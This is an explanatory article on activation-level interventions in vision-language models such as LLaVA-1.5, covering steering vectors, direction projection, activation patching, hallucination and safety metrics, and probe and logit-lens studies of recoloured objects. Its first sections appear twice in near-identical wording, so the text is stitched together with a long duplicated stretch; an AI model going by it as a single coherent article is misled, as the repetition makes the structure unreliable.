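# Where to intervene in a vision-language model: vision encoder, connector or language layers

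## The parts of a vision-language model and the ways to change them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text. Most of the models whose internals researchers can examine have the same three components. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors. A connector converts those into vectors that a language model can use. The language model, or decoder, then processes these vectors and the text, and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

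Retraining can change how a vision-language model behaves, but it often takes fewer resources to leave the weights alone and change the activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. These numbers go through an encoder, a connector and dozens of decoder layers, and the same change can reverse the model's answer in one place and have no effect in another. Research on this deals almost entirely with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders cannot access the activations of a commercial model that runs on its owner's servers.

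### One photograph through LLaVA-1.5-7B

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, whose 7-billion-parameter version appears often in this research. We can trace the path through the model with one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt and a question about the shirt's colour.

The photograph first reaches the vision encoder, a version of CLIP, which was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, the output size given in *X-LLaVA* (2024). The encoder has 24 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) confirms, and in every layer each patch can draw on information from all the others.

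LLaVA takes its image features from layer 23 of the vision encoder's 24 layers (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models*). Editing the output of layer 24 therefore cannot change LLaVA's answer, because the rest of the model doesn't use that output. Li and colleagues also trained five copies of the model, each on features from a different layer (6, 12, 18, 23 or 24). Layer 23 gave the best average over 18 benchmarks, though layer 18 came within a hundredth of it on a normalised scale and did slightly better on a test of whether the model mentions objects that aren't in the image. Layer 6 scored far lower.

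The connector, a two-layer MLP (a small feed-forward network), then maps each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, which is the width of the decoder according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026). It processes each patch separately, so it cannot mix information from different parts of the picture. It outputs 576 image tokens, which go where words would but are not words themselves. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that a connector's output has no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

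The decoder, Vicuna-7B, has 32 layers and holds more than 95% of the model's parameters. The question's tokens become 4,096-number vectors too, and they follow the image tokens in a single sequence. Each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l. The term a is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions, and f is the output of the feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. After layer 32, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, the answer includes "yellow".

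In the decoder, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Since the image tokens come before the question, their vectors are the same whether the question is about the shirt or the weather. Information from the image can affect the answer only by moving through attention from the image positions to the text positions, somewhere in those 32 layers. Once it has moved, editing the image tokens no longer changes it, and an edit after the final layer has no effect on the answer.

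Other models depart from this plan. A Q-Former, the connector in InstructBLIP, condenses the patches into a smaller set of vectors. Cross-attention models such as LLaMA-3.2 11B keep the image features out of the token sequence, and certain decoder layers attend to them separately. DeepStack-style models, the subject of *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), feed image features into several decoder layers as well as the input. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder; a single linear projection sends 280 image tokens straight into the decoder. The figure of 280 comes from *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The seven models tested in that paper have between 28 and 48 decoder layers, so "layer 14" is halfway through the shallowest and less than a third of the way through the deepest.

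### Sites and edits

An intervention site is a combination of component, layer and token positions, such as all 576 image tokens at layer 14 of the decoder. "Layer 14" alone doesn't specify the component or the token positions.

Token positions get the least attention of the three, but they can matter as much as the layer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) swapped the state of only the last prompt token in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The swap had very little effect through the middle of the decoder and began to shift the answer only around layers 21 to 23. This doesn't mean early layers are useless, because image tokens affect the answer at different layers. Researchers usually select an object's tokens with a box or mask drawn on the picture, but the selection can include surrounding context, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* warns about its own boxes.

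Nearly every edit in this literature is a variant of one of three formulas, where h is the activation at the site and h' is its replacement.

The simplest adds a vector:

h' = h + a·v

The vector v is the steering vector and the number a sets its strength. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2026) adds one vector of 4,096 numbers to every image token at a single decoder layer. The same value of a can have a stronger effect at one layer than at another, because the size of the residual stream changes from layer to layer and the same push changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by rescaling its edit to the same root-mean-square size at every depth. Without some such correction, differences between layers partly reflect how strongly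 each one was steered.

The second formula projects a direction out:

h' = h − (h·u)u

Here u has length one, and h·u is the component of h along u. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h·u is 3 and h' is (0, 4), so the projection removes the first component and leaves the second unchanged. Adding a vector shifts the activation by the same amount for every input, whereas projection removes u in proportion to how much of it the activation contains. A multiplier in front of the second term can make the removal partial. In *Keel* (2026), a frontier model edits the weights of a small vision-language model to remove certain directions from the output of its attention sublayers. These directions grow large in the residual stream when the small model falls into a repetitive loop. Removing them at half strength gave the best accuracy and the fewest cut-off answers. The tests also included a random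 direction of the same size as a control. This control is worth looking for in any such study, because it separates the effect of one particular direction from the effect of disturbing the network at all.

The third formula replaces the activation with one from another run:

h' = h_other

Bhutani and colleagues use activation patching. They run a model once on a clean photograph and once on a blurred, noisy or dark copy that makes it answer wrongly. During the second run, they replace the activations at chosen positions with those from the clean run, leave the other positions alone and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the model then answers correctly, the clean activations at those positions were enough to correct the error. Patching activations from the degraded run into the clean one tests whether the clean activations were necessary for the right answer.

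The replacement can also be an average over many images rather than come from a particular one. Neo and colleagues overwrite chosen image tokens with an average over 50,000 images. This method, called mean ablation, removes what is specific to those tokens while keeping their norms normal. Using zeros would be cruder because image tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens. A row of zeros therefore puts the decoder in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, so we can conclude little from a wrong answer.

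Replacement is mainly a diagnostic tool, since a user with a blurred photograph rarely has the sharp version. A fixed vector or direction, once computed, can be applied to any new input.

### Where steering vectors come from

The standard recipe is a subtraction. Collect examples of the behaviour one wants and examples of the behaviour one does not, run the model on both, record the activations at one site, and take the difference of the averages:

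v = mean(h, good examples) − mean(h, bad examples)

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a variant in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. They took accurate image captions, had a GPT model write a version of each with invented content, and ran both versions through the model with the same picture. At every decoder layer, they subtracted the last token's state for the altered caption from its state for the accurate one. They kept the first principal component of these differences, the main direction the examples share, and dropped the rest as noise from particular pictures. Fifty examples were enough to compute the vectors for all their tests.

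Their encoder vector comes from a different contrast, one that doesn't involve good or bad answers. They masked random patches of an image several times, averaged the encoder's features across the masked copies, and subtracted the features of the untouched image. The vector points from the encoder's normal output towards a steadier one. This matters when judging whether the encoder or the decoder is the better place to steer, because the comparison may change what the vector represents as well as where it is applied.

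Other methods get a vector without subtracting. Shi and colleagues start from a random vector and use gradient descent on a single training example to make the model give more probability to a good caption and less to a bad one. A penalty keeps the vector near a reference point, which they build by generating an image from the model's own caption and comparing it with the original. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes its direction from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict the depth ordering of two objects. It edits activations only at those two objects' tokens, strengthening whichever ordering the probe already finds there.

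A contrast captures every difference between the two sets of examples. If the captions with invented details are also longer, the resulting vector partly represents length. Adding it will shorten the captions, and shorter captions contain fewer invented details even if the model is no more faithful to the picture.

### Grounding, safety and style

Grounding is the degree to which an answer follows what the image shows rather than what the model expects. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses recoloured objects to distinguish between the two. If a model is shown a blue strawberry and asked "What color is this strawberry here?", it should answer "blue", not "red". If the question is what colour a strawberry usually is, "red" is correct, so an edit that forces the model to always follow the picture would make it get this question wrong. Ordinary accuracy scores hide poor grounding because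 the image usually matches what the model expects. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy when counting features of normal subjects but 49.5% when the picture showed an unusual number, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number.

Safety covers refusing to help with harm and, more loosely, avoiding abusive or misleading content and private information inferred from a picture. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a front-door lock and asks how to open it without the owner noticing. The model should refuse to give the steps, but it is too cautious if it also refuses to say what make the lock is.

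Style is how a response conveys a given piece of content. Liu, Li and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a man's shirt and added the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." "Yellow" was a good answer. "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" is equally true and well grounded, but its style is wrong for that request. The model gave the short answer when training had only aligned the image features with the language model, which suggests that the ability to follow a format instruction came with the decoder.

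They also describe the opposite fault in InstructBLIP, which replied "yes" when asked to explain in detail whether a scene was unusual. One cause they propose is that InstructBLIP's training tuned only the Q-Former, so the image tokens had to control the length of the answer, and the Q-Former may be too small to do that. This is a plausible early guess about which component controls style, but they did not test it in isolation.

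### How the experiments keep score

CHAIR measures invented objects in captions by checking each object a caption mentions against the objects known to be in the picture. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. For example, if one caption mentions four objects, one of them invented, and another mentions six real objects, CHAIR-S is 50% and CHAIR-I is 10%.

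CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I both fall if the model says less, so careful studies also report recall, the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the unedited baseline scored 53.0 on CHAIR-S and 14.0 on CHAIR-I, with recall of 81.0. Computing a new steering vector for every picture reduced CHAIR-S to 47.8 and lowered recall by about one point. Applying a vector from one randomly chosen picture to 500 others gave a CHAIR-S of 51.4 ± 3.11. They read this as evidence that such vectors carry over from picture to picture. That may be true, but the 1.6-point improvement in CHAIR-S is smaller than the 3.11-point spread.

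POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The absent objects it asks about are random in one subset, common in another, and in the third, called adversarial, they are objects that tend to appear alongside what the picture does contain. The adversarial subset is the hardest. Papers report accuracy or F1, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers. It helps to look at both, because "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, so a model that always answers yes gets 50% accuracy but an F1 of about 67.

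POPE scores are hard to compare between papers. Liu, Li and colleagues, who developed LLaVA-1.5, report F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 for the 7B model on the three subsets, an average of 85.9. Liu, Ye and colleagues report 79.4 for an unedited LLaVA-1.5 and 85.9 with steering, so steering appears only to match the score the developers had already published without it. The question sets, prompts and decoding settings may well differ between the two papers. The gain from steering can still be real, but it is only a gain over the second paper's own baseline.

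The usual measures of safety are refusal rate and attack success rate. Refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, which should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. On harmful requests, the two rates may not add up to 100%, because the model can also produce garbled text. For example, a heavily steered model might refuse 60 of 100 harmful requests, give harmful answers to 25 and produce garbled text for 15, for an attack success rate of 25%. A model that produced only garbled text would have an attack success rate of zero. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the model answers ordinary questions.

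### Four questions that get mixed up

The question "Where is the visual information?" can mean at least four different things, and the answers can lie in different parts of the same model.

Linear probes and the logit lens test where information is *readable* in a model. The logit lens passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer to see which answer scores highest. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the coordinates of points in scatter plots. The probes reached 100% accuracy in the vision encoders of all three models tested. But two of the models, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, listed the coordinates correctly only about 20% of the time on crowded plots. Tartaglini and colleagues note that a probe may rely on features that the rest of the model does not use.

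Being able to read information from a component helps locate a fault mostly by ruling that component out. If the coordinates can be read from the encoder, the encoder did not lose them. Tartaglini and colleagues place the fault at the handoff between vision and language. In support, they show that the two weaker models improved on most of the basic tasks when given the correct coordinates as text. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) reach a different diagnosis for recoloured objects in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They studied models that call a blue banana yellow and found the colour encoded about as strongly when the models failed as when they succeeded. They blame the way the decoder weighs the image against expectation. I see no conflict between the two findings, since one concerns coordinates and the other colours, but neither settles where grounding errors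 in general come from.

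## The parts of a vision-language model and the ways to change them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text in reply. Most of the models whose internals researchers can examine have the same three components. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of feature vectors. A connector converts those into vectors that a language model can use. The language model, or decoder, processes these vectors along with the text and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

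Retraining can change a vision-language model's behavior, but it often takes less compute to leave the weights alone and change the activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. These numbers go through an encoder, a connector and dozens of decoder layers, and the same change can overturn an answer in one place and do nothing in another. Research on this deals almost entirely with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because outsiders can't access the activations of a commercial model that runs on its owner's servers.

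### One photograph through LLaVA-1.5-7B

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, whose 7-billion-parameter version is often used in this research. We can trace the path from input to answer with one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt and a question about the shirt's colour.

The photograph first reaches the vision encoder, a version of CLIP, which was trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder processes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. Each patch becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, the output size that *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports. The encoder has 24 layers, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) confirms, and in every layer each patch can use information from all the others.

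LLaVA takes its features from layer 23 of the 24, as Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models*. An edit to the output of layer 24 therefore cannot change LLaVA's answer. Li and colleagues also trained five copies of the model, each on features from a different layer (6, 12, 18, 23 or 24). Layer 23 gave the best average over 18 benchmarks, and layer 6 gave a much lower one. Layer 18 came within a hundredth of the best average on a normalised scale and did slightly better than layer 23 on a test for hallucinated objects.

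The connector, a two-layer MLP (a small feed-forward network), then maps each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, which is the width of the decoder according to *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026). It processes each patch separately, so it cannot mix information from different parts of the picture. It produces 576 image tokens. These go where words would go, but Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that a connector's output has no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

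The decoder, Vicuna-7B, has 32 layers and holds more than 95% of the model's parameters. The question's tokens become 4,096-number vectors too, and they follow the image tokens in a single sequence. Each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l. The term a is the output of the attention sublayer, which brings in information from other positions, and f is the output of the feed-forward sublayer, which processes each position separately. After layer 32, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, its answer includes "yellow".

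In the decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The image tokens come before the question, so their vectors are the same whatever the question is. Attention must carry any image information used in the answer from the image positions to the text positions within the decoder's 32 layers. Once that has happened, it is too late to change the answer by editing the image tokens, and editing them after the final layer has no effect.

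Other models depart from this plan. A Q-Former, the connector in InstructBLIP, condenses the patches into a smaller set of vectors. Cross-attention models such as LLaMA-3.2 11B keep the image features out of the token sequence, and certain decoder layers access them through cross-attention. DeepStack-style models, the subject of *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), feed image features into several decoder layers as well as the input. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder; a single linear projection sends 280 image tokens straight into the decoder. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the 280-token figure. The seven models it tests have between 28 and 48 decoder layers, so layer 14 is halfway through the shallowest and less than a third of the way through the deepest.

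### Sites and edits

An intervention site consists of a component, a layer and a set of token positions, such as "the decoder, layer 14, all 576 image tokens", so "layer 14" alone does not specify one.

Token positions are the easiest of the three to overlook, and they can matter as much as the layer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-3B that swapped the state of only the last prompt token. The swap did very little through the middle of the decoder and began to shift the answer only around layers 21 to 23. Edits to the image tokens take effect at different layers, so this result doesn't show that early layers are useless. Researchers usually select an object's tokens with a box or mask drawn on the picture, and the selection can include surrounding context, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* warns about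 its own boxes.

Most edits in this literature are variants of three formulas, in which h is the activation at the site and h' is its replacement.

The simplest adds a vector:

h' = h + a·v

The vector v is the steering vector and the number a sets its strength. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, add one vector of 4,096 numbers to every image token at a single decoder layer. The same value of a can have a different strength at different layers, because the residual stream changes in size from layer to layer and the strength of an edit depends on its size relative to the stream. Without a correction, a comparison of layers partly reflects these differences in strength. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, correct for this by rescaling their edit to the same root-mean-square size at every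 depth.

The second formula projects a direction out:

h' = h − (h·u)u

Here u has length one, and h·u measures how far h points along u. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then h·u is 3 and h' is (0, 4), so projection removes the first component and leaves the second unchanged. Adding a vector shifts the activation by the same amount for every input, while projection removes only as much of u as the activation contains.

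A multiplier in front of the second term makes the removal partial, and *Keel* (2026) reports a case in which partial removal worked better. The edit removes from the attention sublayers' output the directions that grow large in the residual stream when a model falls into a repetitive loop. Half strength gave the best accuracy and the fewest cut-off answers. The tests also included a random direction of the same size. This control is worth looking for in any study of this kind because it separates the effect of a particular direction from the effect of disturbing the network at all.

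The third formula replaces the activation with one from another run:

h' = h_other

Bhutani and colleagues use activation patching. They run a model once on a clean photograph and once on a degraded copy (blurred, noisy or dark, for instance) that makes it answer wrongly. In the second run, they replace the states only at chosen positions with those from the clean run, then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the right answer returns, those clean states were enough to correct the answer. Patching states from the degraded run into the clean one instead tests whether the clean states were necessary.

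The replacement can also be an average. Neo and colleagues overwrite chosen image tokens with the mean over 50,000 images, a method called mean ablation. This removes what is specific to those tokens while keeping their magnitude normal. Replacing them with zeros is cruder. Image tokens typically have much larger magnitudes than text tokens, so zeros put the decoder in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and a wrong answer is then only weak evidence that the model needed the removed information.

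Replacement is mainly a diagnostic tool, because a user with a blurred photograph rarely has the sharp version. Once someone has computed a fixed vector or direction, they can apply it to any new input.

### Where steering vectors come from

The standard recipe is a subtraction. Collect examples of the behaviour one wants and examples of the behaviour one does not, run the model on both, record the activations at one site, and take the difference of the averages:

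v = mean(h, good examples) − mean(h, bad examples)

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) use a variant in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. They took accurate image captions, had a GPT model write a version of each with invented content, and ran both versions through the model with the same picture. At every decoder layer, they subtracted the last token's state for the invented caption from its state for the accurate one. They kept the first principal component of these differences, which is the main direction the examples have in common, and discarded the rest as noise from particular pictures. They computed the vectors for all their tests from fifty examples.

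Their encoder vector comes from a different contrast. They made several copies of an image with random patches masked, averaged the encoder's features across the copies, and subtracted the features of the original image. The resulting vector points from the encoder's normal output towards a steadier one, and computing it requires no good or bad answers. Comparing steering in the encoder with steering in the decoder may therefore change what the vector means as well as where it is applied, which makes it harder to judge which site is better.

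Some methods get a vector without subtracting. Shi and colleagues start from a random vector and use a single training example to adjust it by gradient descent until the model gives more probability to a good caption and less to a bad one. A penalty keeps the vector near a reference point. To build that point, they have an image generator draw the model's own caption, then compare the drawing with the original picture. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes its direction from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict the depth order of two objects. The edit applies only at those two objects' tokens and strengthens whichever order the probe already finds there.

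A contrast captures every difference between the two sets of examples. If the captions with invented details are also longer, the resulting vector will partly represent length. Adding it will shorten the captions, and shorter captions contain fewer invented details even if the model is no more faithful to the picture.

### Grounding, safety and style

Grounding is the degree to which an answer follows what the image shows rather than what the model has learned is typical. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) separates the two using recoloured objects. When a model is shown a blue strawberry and asked "What color is this strawberry here?", the correct answer is "blue", not "red". If the question is what colour a strawberry usually is, "red" is correct, so an edit that forces the model to always follow the image would break its answers to such questions. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal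 poor grounding, because the typical answer usually matches the image. In *CounterCount* (2026), 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy when counting features of normal subjects but 49.5% when the image showed an unusual number, and most of the wrong answers were the usual number.

Safety means that the model refuses to help with harm and, more loosely, that it avoids abusive or misleading content and private information inferred from a picture. For example, if a user sends a photograph of a front-door lock and asks how to open it without the owner noticing, the model should decline to give the steps. A model that also refuses to identify the make of the lock is too cautious.

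Style is how a response expresses a given piece of content. Liu, Li and colleagues asked for the colour of a man's shirt and added the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The good answer was "Yellow." The reply "The man is wearing a yellow shirt" is equally true and well grounded, but its style is wrong for that request. They obtained the short answer when training had only aligned the image features with the language model, which suggests that the language model could already follow format instructions.

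They also describe the opposite fault in InstructBLIP, which replied "yes" when asked to explain in detail whether a scene was unusual. They propose that this happened partly because InstructBLIP's training tuned only the Q-Former, so the image tokens had to control the length of the answer, and the Q-Former may be too small for that. This early guess about which component governs style is plausible, but they did not test it in isolation.

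### How the experiments keep score

CHAIR measures invented objects in captions by checking every object a caption mentions against a list of what the picture contains. CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. If one caption names four objects, one of them invented, and another names six real objects, CHAIR-S is 50% and CHAIR-I is 10%.

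Both numbers can fall simply because the model writes less, so careful studies also report recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the unedited baseline scored 53.0 on CHAIR-S and 14.0 on CHAIR-I, with recall of 81.0. Computing a new steering vector for every picture lowered CHAIR-S to 47.8 and recall by about one point. A vector from one randomly chosen picture, applied to 500 others, gave a CHAIR-S of 51.4 ± 3.11. Shi and colleagues read this as evidence that such vectors transfer between pictures. They may, but the 1.6-point drop in CHAIR-S is smaller than the scatter.

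POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The absent objects it asks about are random in one subset, common in another, and likely to appear alongside the image's actual contents in the third. This third subset, called adversarial, is the hardest. Papers report accuracy or F1, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers. Both are worth checking because "yes" is the correct answer to half the questions, so a model that always answers yes gets 50% accuracy but an F1 of about 67.

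POPE scores are hard to compare between papers. Liu, Li and colleagues, who developed LLaVA-1.5, report F1 scores of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the three subsets, an average of 85.9. Liu, Ye and colleagues report 79.4 for an unedited LLaVA-1.5 and 85.9 with steering, so the steered score only matches the one the developers had already published without steering. The question sets, prompts and decoding settings may well differ between the two papers. The gain in the second paper can still be real, but only relative to that paper's own baseline.

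The usual safety measures are refusal rate and attack success rate. Refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, which should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The two need not add up to 100%. Out of 100 harmful requests, a heavily steered model might refuse 60, give harmful answers to 25 and produce garbled text for 15, for an attack success rate of 25%. A model that produced only garbled text would have an attack success rate of 0%, so a low rate means little unless we also know how well the model answers ordinary questions.

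### Four questions that get mixed up

The question "Where is the visual information?" can mean at least four different things, and the answers can lie in different parts of the same model.

Linear probes and the logit lens test where information is *readable*. The logit lens passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer to see which answer scores highest. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read the coordinates of points in scatter plots. The probes reached 100% accuracy in the vision encoders of all three models tested. Yet two of those models, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, listed the coordinates correctly only about 20% of the time on crowded plots. Tartaglini and colleagues caution that a probe may rely on features that the rest of the model ignores.

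Knowing where information can be read helps locate a fault mostly by ruling out components. If the coordinates can be read from the encoder, for example, the encoder did not lose them. Tartaglini and colleagues place the fault at the handoff between vision and language. In support, they show that the two weaker models did much better on the basic tasks when given the correct coordinates in text. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) reach a different diagnosis for recoloured objects in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They studied models that call a blue banana yellow and found the colour encoded about as strongly in the failures as in the successes. They attribute the failures to how the decoder weighs the image against expectation. Both diagnoses can be right for their own tasks, but neither establishes where grounding errors come from in general.

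*Leverage* is how much an edit of fixed strength at a site changes the final output. A layer can lose leverage even when the information can still be read from it. Bhutani and colleagues found that probes and the logit lens still worked in layers where restoring the image tokens no longer repaired the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that their edit could lose most of its effect at a depth where the answer, as measured with the lens, was still forming. So a layer that cleanly separates good and bad cases may not be worth editing. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore chooses its layer by testing candidates on held-out questions. Layer 30 worked best for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the only candidates were layers 27 to 31, so the result is not evidence about early layers.

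Finally, an edit that changes many of a model's answers may not improve them. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the states from a run on a normal picture and patched them into the run on the recoloured version, across all token positions at a chosen layer. This flipped 60 to 84% of answers to the expected colour. When they tried instead to steer models towards what the picture shows, the best gain was 3.8%, and some settings made the results worse.

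Zhou and colleagues show that one edit can both help and hurt. They average out the image tokens and subtract the preference that remains. If a picture shows a yellow bus, subtracting a leftover preference for red can correct the answer, but subtracting one for yellow can ruin a correct answer. The subtraction raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy by 7.68 points on attribute questions where the leftover preference was misleading, but lowered it by 4.92 points over the full set of attribute questions.

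## What layer readouts and activation patching show about visual information

A model that calls a blue banana yellow may have lost the blue before it reached the decoder, or the blue may have reached the decoder and the model gave the usual colour anyway. Editing the decoder could fix the second fault by strengthening the colour information, but it can't recover information lost in the vision encoder or connector. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute such errors to the second fault. Their results from ten open-weight models support this for recoloured objects, though some of their most striking numbers are weaker evidence than they seem.

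### The blue banana, layer by layer

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made the pictures for *Pixels Versus Priors*. They collected images of everyday objects on white backgrounds, outlined each object with a segmentation model and shifted its hue without changing its texture or shading. They also resized pairs of objects so that, for example, a fly is bigger than a strawberry. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 493 of the colour examples and 727 of the size examples.

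Suppose the model gets the blue banana and the question "What color is the banana?" Nooralahzadeh and colleagues apply the logit lens to the last prompt token after each decoder layer and compare the scores, or logits, for "blue" and "yellow". In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the expected answer, here "yellow", typically leads at first. The visible answer takes a stable lead at a layer they call the crossover, which is layer 13 or 14 of 32 on average. The visible answer is ahead after the final layer in 91% of the colour examples. They count an example as a failure if the expected answer leads at the end.

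"Blue", "blue" and "blue" with a space in front are separate tokens, so each answer's score is the highest among six such variants. Using six variants instead of one moved BLIP-2's visible answer from about 170th to about third in the vocabulary ranking.

| Model | Crossover for colour (share of depth) | Visible colour leads at the end | Flips per 100, all positions patched | Flips per 100, image tokens patched |
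|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro-7B | 36% | 91% | 82 | 83 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 40% | 82% | 60 | 58 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 91% | 78 | 77 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60% | 96% | 68 | 67 |
| BLIP-2 | 62% | 92% | not run | not run |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 58% | 63 | 51 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 75% | 82 | 57 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 87% | 72 | 72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 91% | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 96% | 84 | 84 |

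An early crossover doesn't make a model reliable. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross at similar depths, but one ends with the visible colour ahead far more often. The crossover comes earlier in larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, but later in the larger LLaVA-1.5, at 52% of depth instead of 42%.

The size examples give crossovers between 47% and 70% of depth in the smaller models, in a different order. These results are harder to trust because agreement with the original result fell to between 48% and 54%, near chance, when the question asked which object was smaller instead of bigger. This suggests that the models were partly responding to the keyword. The colour results were steadier, with the same colour winning 94% of the time across eight wordings in three models.

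A bigger problem is that the lens compares only two words. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next, the visible colour ranked somewhere between 69th and 559th after the final layer, so the model was about to produce some other token, perhaps the start of a full sentence. InternVL2-8B's visible colour leads in 58% of examples, yet the same paper reports 83.6% accuracy on 293 of those examples before any steering, so the two measures can't be counting the same thing. If that accuracy holds for the full set, InternVL2-8B gets about 80 colours wrong, while 212 examples count as failures under the lens, and more than half of those 212 would be correct answers.

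### Encoding in right and wrong answers

To check whether failures begin with a weak visual signal, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the blue banana and the original yellow one, and measured the distance between the two internal states. If a model had not encoded the colour change, the two states would be nearly the same. They measured this distance three quarters of the way to the crossover, then compared examples where the model went on to answer with the visible colour with examples where it did not.

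The average distance in the successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average in the failures. In six of the ten models, the difference was not statistically significant. In three of the other four, the average distance was larger in the failures, the opposite of what weak encoding would produce. In the remaining model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is often studied in this literature, the average distance was 32.0 in the successes and 26.8 in the failures (p = 0.002). This result is based on only 33 failures, but it is the one result in the set that suggests weaker encoding.

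The linear probes give stronger evidence. A tenth of the way into the decoder, they separated the visual attribute with an AUC between 0.865 in LLaVA-Next and 1.000 in InternVL2-8B. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes' confidence hardly differed between successes and failures. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it was 0.653 when the visible colour went on to win and 0.650 when it lost, so the exception in the distances doesn't appear here. Still, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better test whether the models encode the colour itself or something correlated with it, since an orange elephant may differ from a grey one in more than colour.

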